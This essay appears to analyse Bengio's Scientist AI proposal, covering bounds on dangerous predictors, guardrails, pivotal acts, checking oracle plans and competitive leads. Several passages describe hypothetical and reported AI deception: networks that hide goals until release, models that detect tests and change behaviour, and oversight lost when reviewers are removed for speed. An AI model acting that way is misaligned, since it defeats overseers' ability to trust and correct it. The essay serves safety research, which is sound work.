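Consequence-invariance means that training doesn't reward the Predictor for what its answers achieve, which removes the obvious signal that could favour dangerous Predictors. Training might still favour them indirectly, for example if they happen to share some feature that it favours for other reasons.

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues split the bound into parts to examine this. In slightly simplified notation, the dangerous share of one loss band after $t$ steps of training is at most:

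$$\exp\left(K_{\text{train}} + K_{\text{start}} + \log N - d\,\Psi\right)$$

$d$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi$ measures how much rarer each of these ways makes the dangerous Predictors. $N$ is the number of patterns of error that would cause the harm. $K_{\text{start}}$ accounts for a random starting network that is biased towards danger. $K_{\text{train}}$ measures how much information the quantities used in training, such as the direction of the next adjustment, contain about which Predictors are dangerous.

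Bengio and colleagues expect $d\Psi$ to be far larger than the other three terms because $d$ is astronomically large. Suppose $d$ is a million, $\Psi$ is 0.001 and the other terms add up to 100. The bound is then $e^{-900}$, or about $10^{-391}$. If $\Psi$ is 0.0001 instead, the terms cancel and the bound is 1. A tenfold change in $\Psi$, which nobody has measured, takes the result from near certainty to no information. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that $d\Psi$ could fall sharply if the errors that lead to harm barely affect the penalty.

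Errors in neural networks are also often related. Suppose that one Predictor in a million has a bad habit, such as underestimating the harm of any answer that would get it more computing power, and that this habit produces all 100 of the required mistakes. Then at least one Predictor in a million is dangerous, although the calculation that assumes independent mistakes gives a probability of $10^{-200}$. A goal could coordinate many mistakes in this way. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole pattern must still be rare within its loss band, whatever produces it. That may be true, but the Go calculation doesn't establish it.

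There is good reason to think training would remove many such habits. While a network is still crude, it will sometimes slant a forecast at the wrong moment and lose accuracy. Training then weakens whatever caused the slant, and no reward for influencing the world makes up for the lost accuracy. An honest network also doesn't have to learn to hide anything, so it is probably easier for training to find.

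This reason doesn't cover a network that learns to recognise training before it starts slanting its answers. Such a network would score as well as an honest one until it was released. Sceptics reply that a network that printed a picture of a paperclip after release would also score as well, yet nobody expects training to produce such a network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because skill at pursuing accuracy by any available means might help a network during training, while printing paperclips wouldn't. But it does show that people who predict hidden goals need to explain why training would produce them.

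Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing language models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Those models were trained to imitate people and seek rewards, so the studies aren't direct evidence about a Predictor. But they suggest that a capable Predictor might also be able to tell training from use.

### What the Predictor might not report

A predictor could also learn something that never shows up in its answers. Getting an AI to report what it has learned is called eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk. If a network can contain one estimate of harm and report another, an honest-looking answer is only weak evidence of what the network has learned.

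The Explainer is meant to help with this. It states its reasons in ordinary language, the Predictor assigns each reason a probability, and the final answer depends on these probabilities. If the reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities become inconsistent and training penalises them. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. They argue that for this hidden knowledge to cause harm, the network's answers would still have to differ from the posterior in a coordinated way, so the argument again depends on how rare such patterns are.

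Bengio's more modest claim in the talk was that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor might still answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out, but people could trust its confident answers. An owner can handle this by treating "unknown" as a reason not to act. Questions about future harm rarely have certain answers, so she would ask whether the probability of harm is within a given range. That question has a definite answer once the prior and the data are fixed.

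When a listener asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned getting the Predictor to attach the right meaning to statements whose truth nobody has directly observed. He couldn't completely rule out that these meanings would drift. For instance, "this crossing is safe" might come to mean something closer to "nobody has complained about this crossing". He expected that researchers could design tests for such drift.

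Bengio and colleagues also consider what happens if the data seem to point to a malicious agent somewhere in the world. They reply that the posterior would give weight to the agent's existence without becoming an agent itself. It would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent might do, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply is reasonable as long as the prior is neutral, which the argument assumes.

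### A theorem that rests on arguments

The inequality is a theorem, but its usefulness depends on two numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues support that with informal arguments and report no experiment that measures either number. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and described it there as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. But LawZero also said that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which no one has shown for a real system.

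Readers who reject the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can rely on a simpler result in the paper. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the Predictor's risk eventually falls within the limit too. This result doesn't depend on what training might favour. But every developer has to stop training at some point, and the result doesn't show when it is safe to stop.

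Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be much less informative. If 1,000 independently trained Predictors were all found safe, and the search never missed a dangerous one, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of Predictors trained this way are dangerous. That would be encouraging, but the bound is far above $10^{-200}$. A dangerous Predictor might also pass by recognising that it was being tested.

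## Could people carry out an oracle's advice well enough and soon enough?

Suppose the Predictor has no hidden goals, and its owner has used it to find a sound plan for getting five rival developers to stop building dangerous agents. People still have to carry out every part of it.

People could fail to carry out an oracle's plan in several ways. They may not understand it well enough to follow it. They may be unable to check it, and so have to follow it blindly or ignore it. They may finish too late. Rivals may respond in a way the plan doesn't cover, and people may ruin the plan when they try to adapt it. An agent could also make mistakes or run out of time, but it works much faster than a committee and doesn't have to explain each step to anyone.

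### Checking a plan that nobody could have written

People would still have reason to check a plan from an honest oracle. The owner may have asked the wrong question, or the plan may reach its goal by means she would reject. The officials whose help she needs may also have no reason to trust the oracle.

In the edition of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky argues that no AI output that people can check first and then use safely could save the world. He reasons that if people couldn't have made a plan themselves, it must rely on at least one thing they don't know, namely that these actions lead to the result they want, so they can't work out everything the plan will do from their own knowledge. If they could foresee all its effects, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field. He regards a checkable pivotal plan as another kind of pivotal weak act, and he denies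 that such acts exist.

Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. Even with the complete design, people of that time wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they didn't know. He mainly means this as a warning about human minds. He thinks people understand their own minds so poorly that a strategy for manipulating them could work even if they had read it beforehand.

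The thirteenth-century readers could also build the machine and feel the air. A test like this can confirm that a design works even if nobody understands why, but it is much worse at revealing side effects. Engineers in the 1930s could easily confirm that new refrigerants called CFCs kept food cold. Chemists didn't work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. Formal proofs are the best case, because a simple program can check every line of a proof that no mathematician could have found, as the machine-checked results of 2026 show. In mathematics, people can safely use work far beyond their own abilities because the claims are precise and no adversary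 is trying to make them false during the check.

A plan against rivals lacks both advantages. Suppose it has five points at which the rivals could respond, and ten possible responses at each. The plan then has to work for every sequence of responses:

$$10^5 = 100{,}000$$

At one minute per sequence, checking every sequence would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. By contrast, the answer to 83 × 97 needs checking only once. The rivals may also think of an eleventh response that nobody has listed.

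Bengio and colleagues hope to make Scientist AI's answers easier to check by having it explain them. It would give a short summary, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify any part, then question that justification too. The thirteenth-century readers could have asked why the air comes out cold and kept asking until they had learned some physics, though that might have taken them years. Bengio and colleagues also expect that the system's quick answers will often be more precise than anything it can explain. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but may not be able to explain how she judges its movement in everyday life.

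Yudkowsky's standard is stricter than the one people normally use. Cities build bridges without foreseeing every effect, as long as they are confident enough that the effects will be tolerable. His standard is so high because he is thinking of an AI that may be trying to fool its readers, which he compares to a hostile person as clever as they are. If the oracle is honest, it hasn't planned the effects that people fail to foresee in order to harm them. The owner can also ask it how likely the plan is to kill more than a thousand people, but then she is relying on the oracle's honesty, and her own check adds little. So Yudkowsky's claim is probably right about people checking a complicated plan unaided, but it doesn't show that using an honest oracle's plan would be reckless.

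### Two hundred steps

Even people who trust and understand a plan make mistakes when they carry it out. Suppose the owner's plan has 200 steps, her staff get each one right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error is enough to ruin everything. The chance of success is:

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

Now suppose a second person checks each step and catches nine errors in ten. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the plan succeeds much more often:

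$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

If each check takes two hours, 200 of them take 400 hours, which is ten working weeks for one person. Better checking costs more time:

| Checking | Chance that the plan succeeds | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0 |
| One check that catches half of all errors | 37% | 400 |
| One check that catches nine errors in ten | 82% | 400 |
| Two independent checks that each catch nine in ten | 98% | 800 |

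If rivals catch up in three months, the low end of Yudkowsky's estimate, ten weeks would use up most of the owner's time before anybody had built or negotiated anything. If they take two years, the high end, ten weeks would matter much less.

The assumption that one error ruins the plan is also pessimistic. If the plan could survive any two errors, it would succeed about 68% of the time with no checking. An owner who can choose between plans should therefore prefer one with some room for error, even if it otherwise looks slightly worse. For example, a plan to win over ten governments when seven would be enough has room for error, while a plan to melt the world's AI chips has very little.

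Physical work may take longer than the checking. If a step requires special equipment, somebody has to order it, wait for it, install it and troubleshoot it. A better plan can reduce the number of failed attempts, but it can't make a supplier deliver sooner. Faster thinking helps most with plans that consist mainly of software or paperwork.

### What happens when people follow AI instructions

There is little direct evidence about how well people carry out difficult work with an AI's help. The closest thing to a test is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet,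 and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. They worked alone, without a protocol or instructions on which materials to choose.

Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) without it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI helped people get further, though it didn't clearly help them finish.

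The AI in the trial was often wrong, so the trial doesn't cleanly test how well people follow an honest oracle. In a DNA assembly task, it frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Keeping human cells alive is a better comparison, because people managed to get step-by-step instructions for that task. About 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. So AI probably helped, but almost a third of the people who had it still failed. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think people may learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading.

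Those results are about people who couldn't yet do the work, but an AI may also produce more work than capable people can examine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The study analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

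By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The company kept up mostly by relying less on human review and more on automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

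The quality of the code didn't visibly collapse, as the company accepted about the same share of changes as before and didn't have to undo a larger share. This is fairly good news for the owner of an oracle, because it suggests people can hand some of the checking to machines without an immediate disaster. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and barely capture how hard the code will be to maintain. Programmers can also test a change before release and undo it the next day if it causes trouble, but somebody who cuts the power to a rival's data centre can't undo the rival's reaction.

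People who build AI may be reading less code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, whether or not there were signs that AI had written the code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly finds that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects close without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits* also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

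Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy that could also be used for an oracle's plans. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work at short notice and question the people responsible for it, as in the oral defence of a thesis. They couldn't use AI to produce their answers. If nobody could explain an important part, they would have to stop that work and anything that depends on it until somebody could. Suppose people don't understand a quarter of the work. Then 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure:

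$$1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 0.99$$

At no more than 90 minutes per meeting, 17 audits would take up to about 26 hours plus preparation, much less than the 400 hours for checking every step. The audits would test whether people understand the plan, but not whether each step is right. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried such audits yet.

The laboratory trial and the software company study don't show how well experts or governments would carry out an oracle's plan. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience. They suggest that experts may get more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes than those of mid-2025. The study by He and colleagues covered a single company, which aimed to produce more code and where nobody was trying to sabotage the work. A government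 that considered a plan vital could assign hundreds of reviewers to it, rehearse the difficult parts and pay for spare equipment.

Governments have carried out much longer plans than the one in the example. The Apollo programme had far more than 200 steps, and it put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. This is good evidence that large organisations can catch and correct enough of their errors. But eight years is probably too long for a contest between AI developers, and those developers might resist a plan to stop them, whereas Apollo didn't have to overcome that kind of resistance.

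### When rivals respond

Ten weeks of checking also gives rivals ten weeks in which to change the situation. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that one of them does something that makes the plan useless, such as moving its computers to another country. The chance that the plan is still usable after ten weeks and then succeeds is:

$$0.9^{10} \times 0.82 \approx 0.29$$

This is still better than the 13% chance of success without checking, even if the unchecked plan could be finished in a day. But if the weekly chance is 20%, the checked plan succeeds only about 9% of the time, so the owner would do better to skip the checking. The two plans are about equally likely to succeed when the weekly chance is one in six.

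The owner can save time by using more people. If ten reviewers each check 20 steps, they can finish in a week. With a 10% weekly chance of a disruptive response, the plan then succeeds about 74% of the time. But none of the ten has read the whole plan, so they may miss a danger that comes from several steps together. Dividing the work also assumes that people can check the steps separately, which they can't do if step 90 depends on how a rival reacted to step 89.

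She could instead ask the oracle for a plan that says what to do after each possible response. The plan would again have to cover all 100,000 sequences, and nearly all the work of checking them would be wasted, since the rivals will follow only one. It is much easier to carry out one step, see what the rivals do and ask again.

Suppose that every Monday she asks which of ten possible steps would most increase the chance that all five rivals stop. Her staff take that step, and on Friday they write down what happened. She adds their notes to the next Monday's question.

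Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to keep no memory between questions and to give identical answers to identical questions, so that it would not develop lasting goals or an awareness of its own situation. But the staff's notes now serve as its memory. The oracle supplies the intelligence, the staff supply the ability to act, and the owner supplies the goal. Those are the three components of agency in Bengio's account, so the people and the oracle together behave as an agent, even though the oracle still only answers questions.

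Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way, even without meaning to. Their examples are mostly about misuse, such as developing a new weapon. But a careful owner can also turn it into an agent when she just wants her plan to keep working after her rivals respond.

By Bengio's measure of agency, choosing the best of ten steps once amounts to about 3.3 bits, but doing so every week for 50 weeks amounts to 166 bits, a quarter of his figure for a game of Go. These figures assume that only one of the ten steps would have been good enough each week. If most of them would have worked, the oracle's advice contributed much less.

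The oracle doesn't acquire goals of its own just because people consult it often, but frequent consultation weakens some of the protections against a dangerous plan. A guardrail might reject a request for a complete plan to stop five companies, yet accept 50 smaller questions because each answer seems harmless. The owner also doesn't have to work out beforehand how the steps fit together, because each answer takes account of what the earlier steps achieved.

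Counterfactual queries are also harder to use. The owner can ask what would happen if her staff took a certain step and nobody read the oracle's answer. But the result depends on what the staff do in later weeks, and they plan to ask the oracle about that too. If she tells it to assume they won't ask, it will forecast a future she doesn't expect. If she lets it take its later advice into account, its forecasts again depend partly on what it will tell people to do.

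Unlike with an AI that acts alone, the staff can still refuse a step. How much this matters depends on whether they examine the advice or just approve it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer came to approve about twice as many pull requests without comment, but commented on no more than before. If the owner's staff start to approve every step this way, she could replace them with a short program and the only difference would be speed. Rivals who respond within hours would give her a strong reason to do that.

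Bengio and colleagues want guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent people from turning Scientist AI into an agent, and they stress that technical measures won't be enough. An oracle's owner could also set limits for herself. If she consults the oracle once a month and has people argue about each answer before they act, the result is a slow and fairly weak agent that she can easily stop. But a rival with a fast agent could respond many times between her consultations.

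## How long would the owner of a safe predictor stay ahead of rivals?

Even if the objection is right, the owner of a safe predictor might finish it before anyone builds a dangerous agent, and use the time to prepare. How much this helps depends on how far ahead she is and on whether rivals with agents improve faster than she does.

### Why agents might pull ahead

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gives two reasons to expect agents to beat tools. The first is that people slow things down. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only one part gets faster. If a machine accounts for a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

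$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision a trading program makes, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the overseer.

The overseer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

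A company could lose customers for this reason and still have the best forecasts. Gwern's second argument is more worrying for the owner of a predictor. He thinks agents will also become more intelligent than predictors, because a system that chooses actions can choose how to learn. It can decide which part of a question to focus on, how long to work on it, which examples to study and what experiment to try next.

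Choosing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose engineers want to know the load at which a type of cable snaps, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. If they get results for randomly chosen loads, they need roughly a thousand to find the answer to within about a kilogram. If they choose the loads themselves, they can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on whether the cable snaps, and finish after ten tests, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

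Gwern's best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which took it to professional level. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in those games.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. But the proof is about the best possible agent, not one that a company can build this year. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and may take far more computing power to train. He expects them to beat tools in the long run, and a lead of a few months might be over before then.

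Many of the choices on his list also don't require a system with goals in the outside world. The cable engineers' rule would fit in a few lines of ordinary code. Bengio and colleagues make a similar reply in their 2026 paper, in which separate code that people can inspect would search databases and run programs for the Predictor. If a component learns which searches to make, its designers should reward it for bringing the Predictor closer to the posterior, not for what happens in the world afterwards. This design keeps much of what Gwern describes but rules out training the Predictor on the results of its own advice.

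### Can a system learn causes without acting?

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further than Gwern and argues that a system that never acts may be unable to understand the world at all, however much data it has. The argument comes from causal inference, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl pioneered.

Suppose half of a city's junctions have speed cameras. Of those, 60% have had a fatal crash, compared with 20% of the rest. Perhaps the cameras cause crashes, because drivers brake sharply when they see them. Or perhaps the city puts cameras where people have died. Both theories fit the figures perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if the mayor decided where to put cameras by tossing a coin:

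$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{do}(\text{camera})) = \begin{cases} 0.6 & \text{if cameras cause crashes} \\ 0.4 & \text{if crashes lead to cameras} \end{cases}$$

Under the second theory a camera makes no difference, so the 0.4 is the average for all junctions. We could find out which theory is right by tossing the coin, but not by collecting more figures of the same kind from a thousand other cities.

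A commenter replied that useful assumptions about causes are easy to find, because causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they say what caused something. The commenter said that the dates when the city installed its cameras, or the minutes of the meeting where they were ordered, would probably settle the question. The post's author answered that a system relying on such clues would only be indexing what people already know, and that the order of events doesn't help much. For example, it wouldn't rule out a common cause, such as heavy traffic, which might lead first to cameras and later to deaths.

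The criticism is right about the camera figures, but a predictor's data would also include experiments that people have already run. If another city placed its cameras at random, a predictor can learn as much from the published results as that city did. Learning about causes this way requires someone to intervene, but the predictor doesn't have to be the one who does it.

Bengio's answer for new experiments is that a system can design them using only probabilities, and people can run them. In the mayor's earlier example, the predictor gave a weight of 0.6 to the theory that speed causes most road deaths and 0.4 to the theory that drink-driving does. The value of a trial is the amount by which its outcome $o$ would, on average, reduce the uncertainty about which theory $T$ is true:

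$$I = H(T) - \sum_o P(o)\, H(T \mid o)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when one theory is certain and 1 when two are equally likely, and the mayor starts at 0.97. The mayor could try a lower speed limit on a few roads, which has a 90% chance of cutting deaths if the speed theory is true and a 20% chance if it isn't. On average, this trial would reduce the uncertainty by 0.39 bits. Random breath tests have a 90% chance of cutting deaths if the drink-driving theory is true and a 10% chance if it isn't. They would reduce the uncertainty by 0.51 bits on average, so the mayor should try them first. The predictor calculates these values from probabilities it already has. The police then do the testing, and the result is added to the next dataset.

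So a predictor can help to discover causes without acting, but it has to wait for people. If a trial lasts a week and a person needs half an hour to approve the next one, an agent that skips the approval runs only about 0.3% more trials. If a trial takes half an hour, as the training runs did in Anthropic's study of automated safety research, the agent runs twice as many. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for quick experiments on computers. Much of AI research consists of these, and AI research is where the owner most needs to stay ahead.

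### Could an honest predictor be the more capable one?

Bengio thinks the disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, or may not exist. The case for Scientist AI in his April 2026 interview with Wiblin included the claim that it need not cost more than today's designs and might be more capable as well as more honest. The idea is that a system trained to work out what is true should understand the world better than one trained to write what a person would write. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, adds that agents built on the predictor might also reason better, or at least more clearly.

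Wiblin was sceptical, because if this were true he would expect AI companies to be spending far more on it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand his approach, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also said that competition had left them so focused on short-term survival that they gave all their attention to small changes to the existing recipe. Wiblin suggested that a leading company would be reluctant to move, say, 20% of its staff to a project that might fail, but a company that was already losing might take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, though neither of them named a company that might do it.

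The mathematics has been public since July, but it doesn't show that a safe predictor would perform competitively. Bengio and colleagues write that this depends on assumptions separate from those behind their safety theorem, so a proof that a predictor is probably safe could be correct even if the predictor were mediocre. Until somebody trains one and compares it with an ordinary model of the same size, Wiblin's doubt seems reasonable.

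### A lead of four to seven months

Some groups have measured how far apart AI developers are. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

These gaps are in test results, and a developer could catch up on tests without being able to build everything the leader can. The gaps are also between the leader and open models, and the leader's closest competitors, whose models are closed, are probably less far behind. Four to seven months may therefore overestimate the lead that the owner of a leading predictor would have. That range is close to the three months at the low end of Yudkowsky's estimate.

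If rivals' agents also speed up their research, she has less time still. With a lag of $L$ months and a rival that progresses $r$ times as fast as the owner, the rival reaches her present level after $L/r$ months and draws level with her after $L/(r-1)$:

| Rival's speed of progress | Reaches her present level (4-month lag) | Reaches her present level (7-month lag) | Draws level with her (4-month lag) | Draws level with her (7-month lag) |
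|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 4 months | 7 months | Never | Never |
| 25% faster | 3.2 months | 5.6 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 3.5 months | 4 months | 7 months |

If the owner's present level is already enough to build a dangerous agent, she has only as long as rivals take to reach that level, because the danger starts then even if she has moved further ahead. In the table's worst case she has two months, less than the ten weeks one person would need to check a 200-step plan. But the speeds are invented, and she has longer if rivals need a much higher level than hers to build anything catastrophic.

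She could also shorten the lead by selling access to the predictor. A forum post, *llms as a planning overhang*, argues that language models used as tools don't directly threaten anyone's existence but will speed things up once agents arrive. A developer who can connect a new agent to an excellent planner doesn't have to teach the agent to plan. The post suggests that it might be better to hurry agent research and hold back the planners, so that the first influential agents have less to build on. An owner who worried about this could keep her predictor private, but she would then have less income to spend on staying ahead.

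### What LawZero can afford

LawZero doesn't have the lead that this section has so far assumed. It also can't use a small, cheap predictor as a guardrail. When Bengio launched the organisation in June 2025, he said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He had $30 million and a team of over a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the launch funding as $40 million, possibly the same amount in Canadian dollars.

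By the time Wiblin interviewed Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million. Bengio hoped for hundreds of millions with government support, and said that a true frontier-scale model would cost billions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million (a little over C$160 million) from Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. It also says LawZero is setting up the infrastructure with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

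C$300 million is a little over US$200 million. If a frontier-scale model costs $2 billion, the least that "billions" could mean, the original $35 million would have covered less than 2%. With the new money, LawZero could cover about an eighth if it spent nothing on salaries. It would still need a company, a government or a very rich donor to pay for the rest.

Bengio has never claimed that LawZero has a lead. At the launch he said that the point was to demonstrate the method so that others would pay to train it at full scale. He planned to use open-source models, and if those are about four months behind the best closed ones, the demonstration will probably start with a similar lag. In April he told Wiblin that building the system would take a lot of engineering, more computing power and more people over the next year or two. LawZero's September announcement still describes Scientist AI as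 "being developed". Wiblin mentions critics who worry that it will arrive too late to matter. To have any lead, LawZero would probably need one of the leading developers to adopt its method, or all of them to slow down.

### Pressure from inside the winning project

Even an owner with no rivals left might be short of time. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg starts by granting almost everything a supporter of pivotal acts could want. A team keeps enhancing its members' intelligence, trying each new method on only a quarter of them in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that runs copies of their minds on a computer, keeps them calm and sane, and permanently removes the threat from every competing project. They can then take as long as they like to build a sovereign AI in Bostrom's sense. A majority of the team can vote to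 launch it, and can also take away the votes of any members whom an enhancement is found to have harmed.

The most recently enhanced members then notice that their values have changed. If the others find out, these members will lose their votes, and with them their influence over the sovereign's design. They therefore have a reason to launch the sovereign quickly, and as the most advanced minds in the group they may be able to persuade everyone else. The design might have a flaw that nobody has had time to find. Cederborg's example is a well-known proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity collectively wants. The proposal would have given extra influence to people who value hurting others, and nobody noticed this for years.

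Cederborg accepts that every added detail makes this story less likely. He tells it to show that such a situation could arise, which is a fairly weak conclusion. His second scenario assumes much less. A whole population controls the limited AI, and launching a sovereign takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One group has enough votes today but loses a few every year. If its support is 70% and falls by one point a year, it has a little over three years to launch the design it favours, whether or not anyone has finished checking it.

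This is much easier to believe, because ordinary politics already works this way. A government that had shut down every rival might rush its own project before an election it expected to lose, and a company's founders might do the same before investors replaced them. A safe predictor could warn them that the design probably had a serious flaw, but they might launch it anyway if they thought their opponents would build something worse.

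Cederborg's original title said that a "pivotal act AI" might not buy a lot of time. A commenter objected that an act that doesn't provide ample time isn't pivotal. Others pointed out that Arbital counts running fifty researchers at high speed as pivotal, even though they might fail. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because "pivotal" implied that the shutdown was good. He hadn't meant to take a position on that, since a shutdown also gives somebody a better chance of successfully building the wrong AI. He later described a case in which a shutdown prevents near-certain extinction, so most people would call it pivotal, but the winners still have to choose a design in a hurry.

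Another commenter doubted that anyone can know in advance whether an act will be pivotal. An act is pivotal in the narrower sense if it makes the rivals stop, but under Arbital's definition people would have to see what the winners did next before they could judge whether it was pivotal.

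## What do the proponents of Scientist AI answer?

Bengio and his colleagues want developers to install Scientist AI as a guardrail on their agents, and they hope its benefits will make an international agreement easier to reach. They don't expect a predictor in one laboratory to stop everyone else from building agents. More recently, Bengio has also proposed building a safe agent out of the predictor. The guardrail is their reply to the premise that a passive system can't stop rivals, and the agreement is their reply to the premise that stopping rivals takes a pivotal act. The safe agent is Bengio's reply to the premise that any system able to supply such an act is dangerous.

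### How a guardrail makes a decision

A guardrail blocks an agent's proposed action if a predictor's estimate of the harm exceeds a set threshold. Bengio (2025), in an April talk titled *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compared the agent to a prisoner and the predictor to the guard who holds the keys. The guard must be honest even if the prisoner lies. Bengio thought that companies' existing monitors were too weak to hold very capable agents for long, and that using the best agents as monitors would risk having a guard who also lies. A guard only has to predict an action's consequences, which he thought required no goals.

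Suppose the mayor puts an agent in charge of her city's traffic lights. It proposes to retime all of them overnight, and she will accept at most a 2% chance of a serious pile-up. The predictor has three theories about what would happen:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a pile-up if the theory is true | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers adapt at once | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Drivers are confused for a day | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0045 |
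| The new timings jam the ring road | 0.01 | 80% | 0.0080 |

The last column adds up to 0.0134, so the average estimate is 1.3% and the guardrail lets the action through. But if the ring-road theory is true, the mayor has approved an action with an 80% chance of causing a pile-up.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member is right. If the committee votes, the others may outvote that member. If it always follows whoever predicts the most harm, it can never underestimate the danger, but one crank could block everything. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues also account for plausibility. One of their rules picks the theory with the largest product in the last column, here the ring-road theory, and uses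 that theory's own estimate of 80%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

### What the 2024 theorems guarantee

Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ the theory that this rule picks, $x$ the proposed action with its context, and $H$ the harm. Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough data $D$:

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$$

As data accumulate, the true theory eventually gets the largest weight. After that, another theory can have a larger product of weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does, so the real danger is no greater than the guardrail's estimate.

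The theorem assumes that the system considers the true theory and gives it a starting weight above zero, and that the data are independent draws from one unchanging source. It also doesn't establish how much data is enough, so the mayor couldn't tell whether she had enough.

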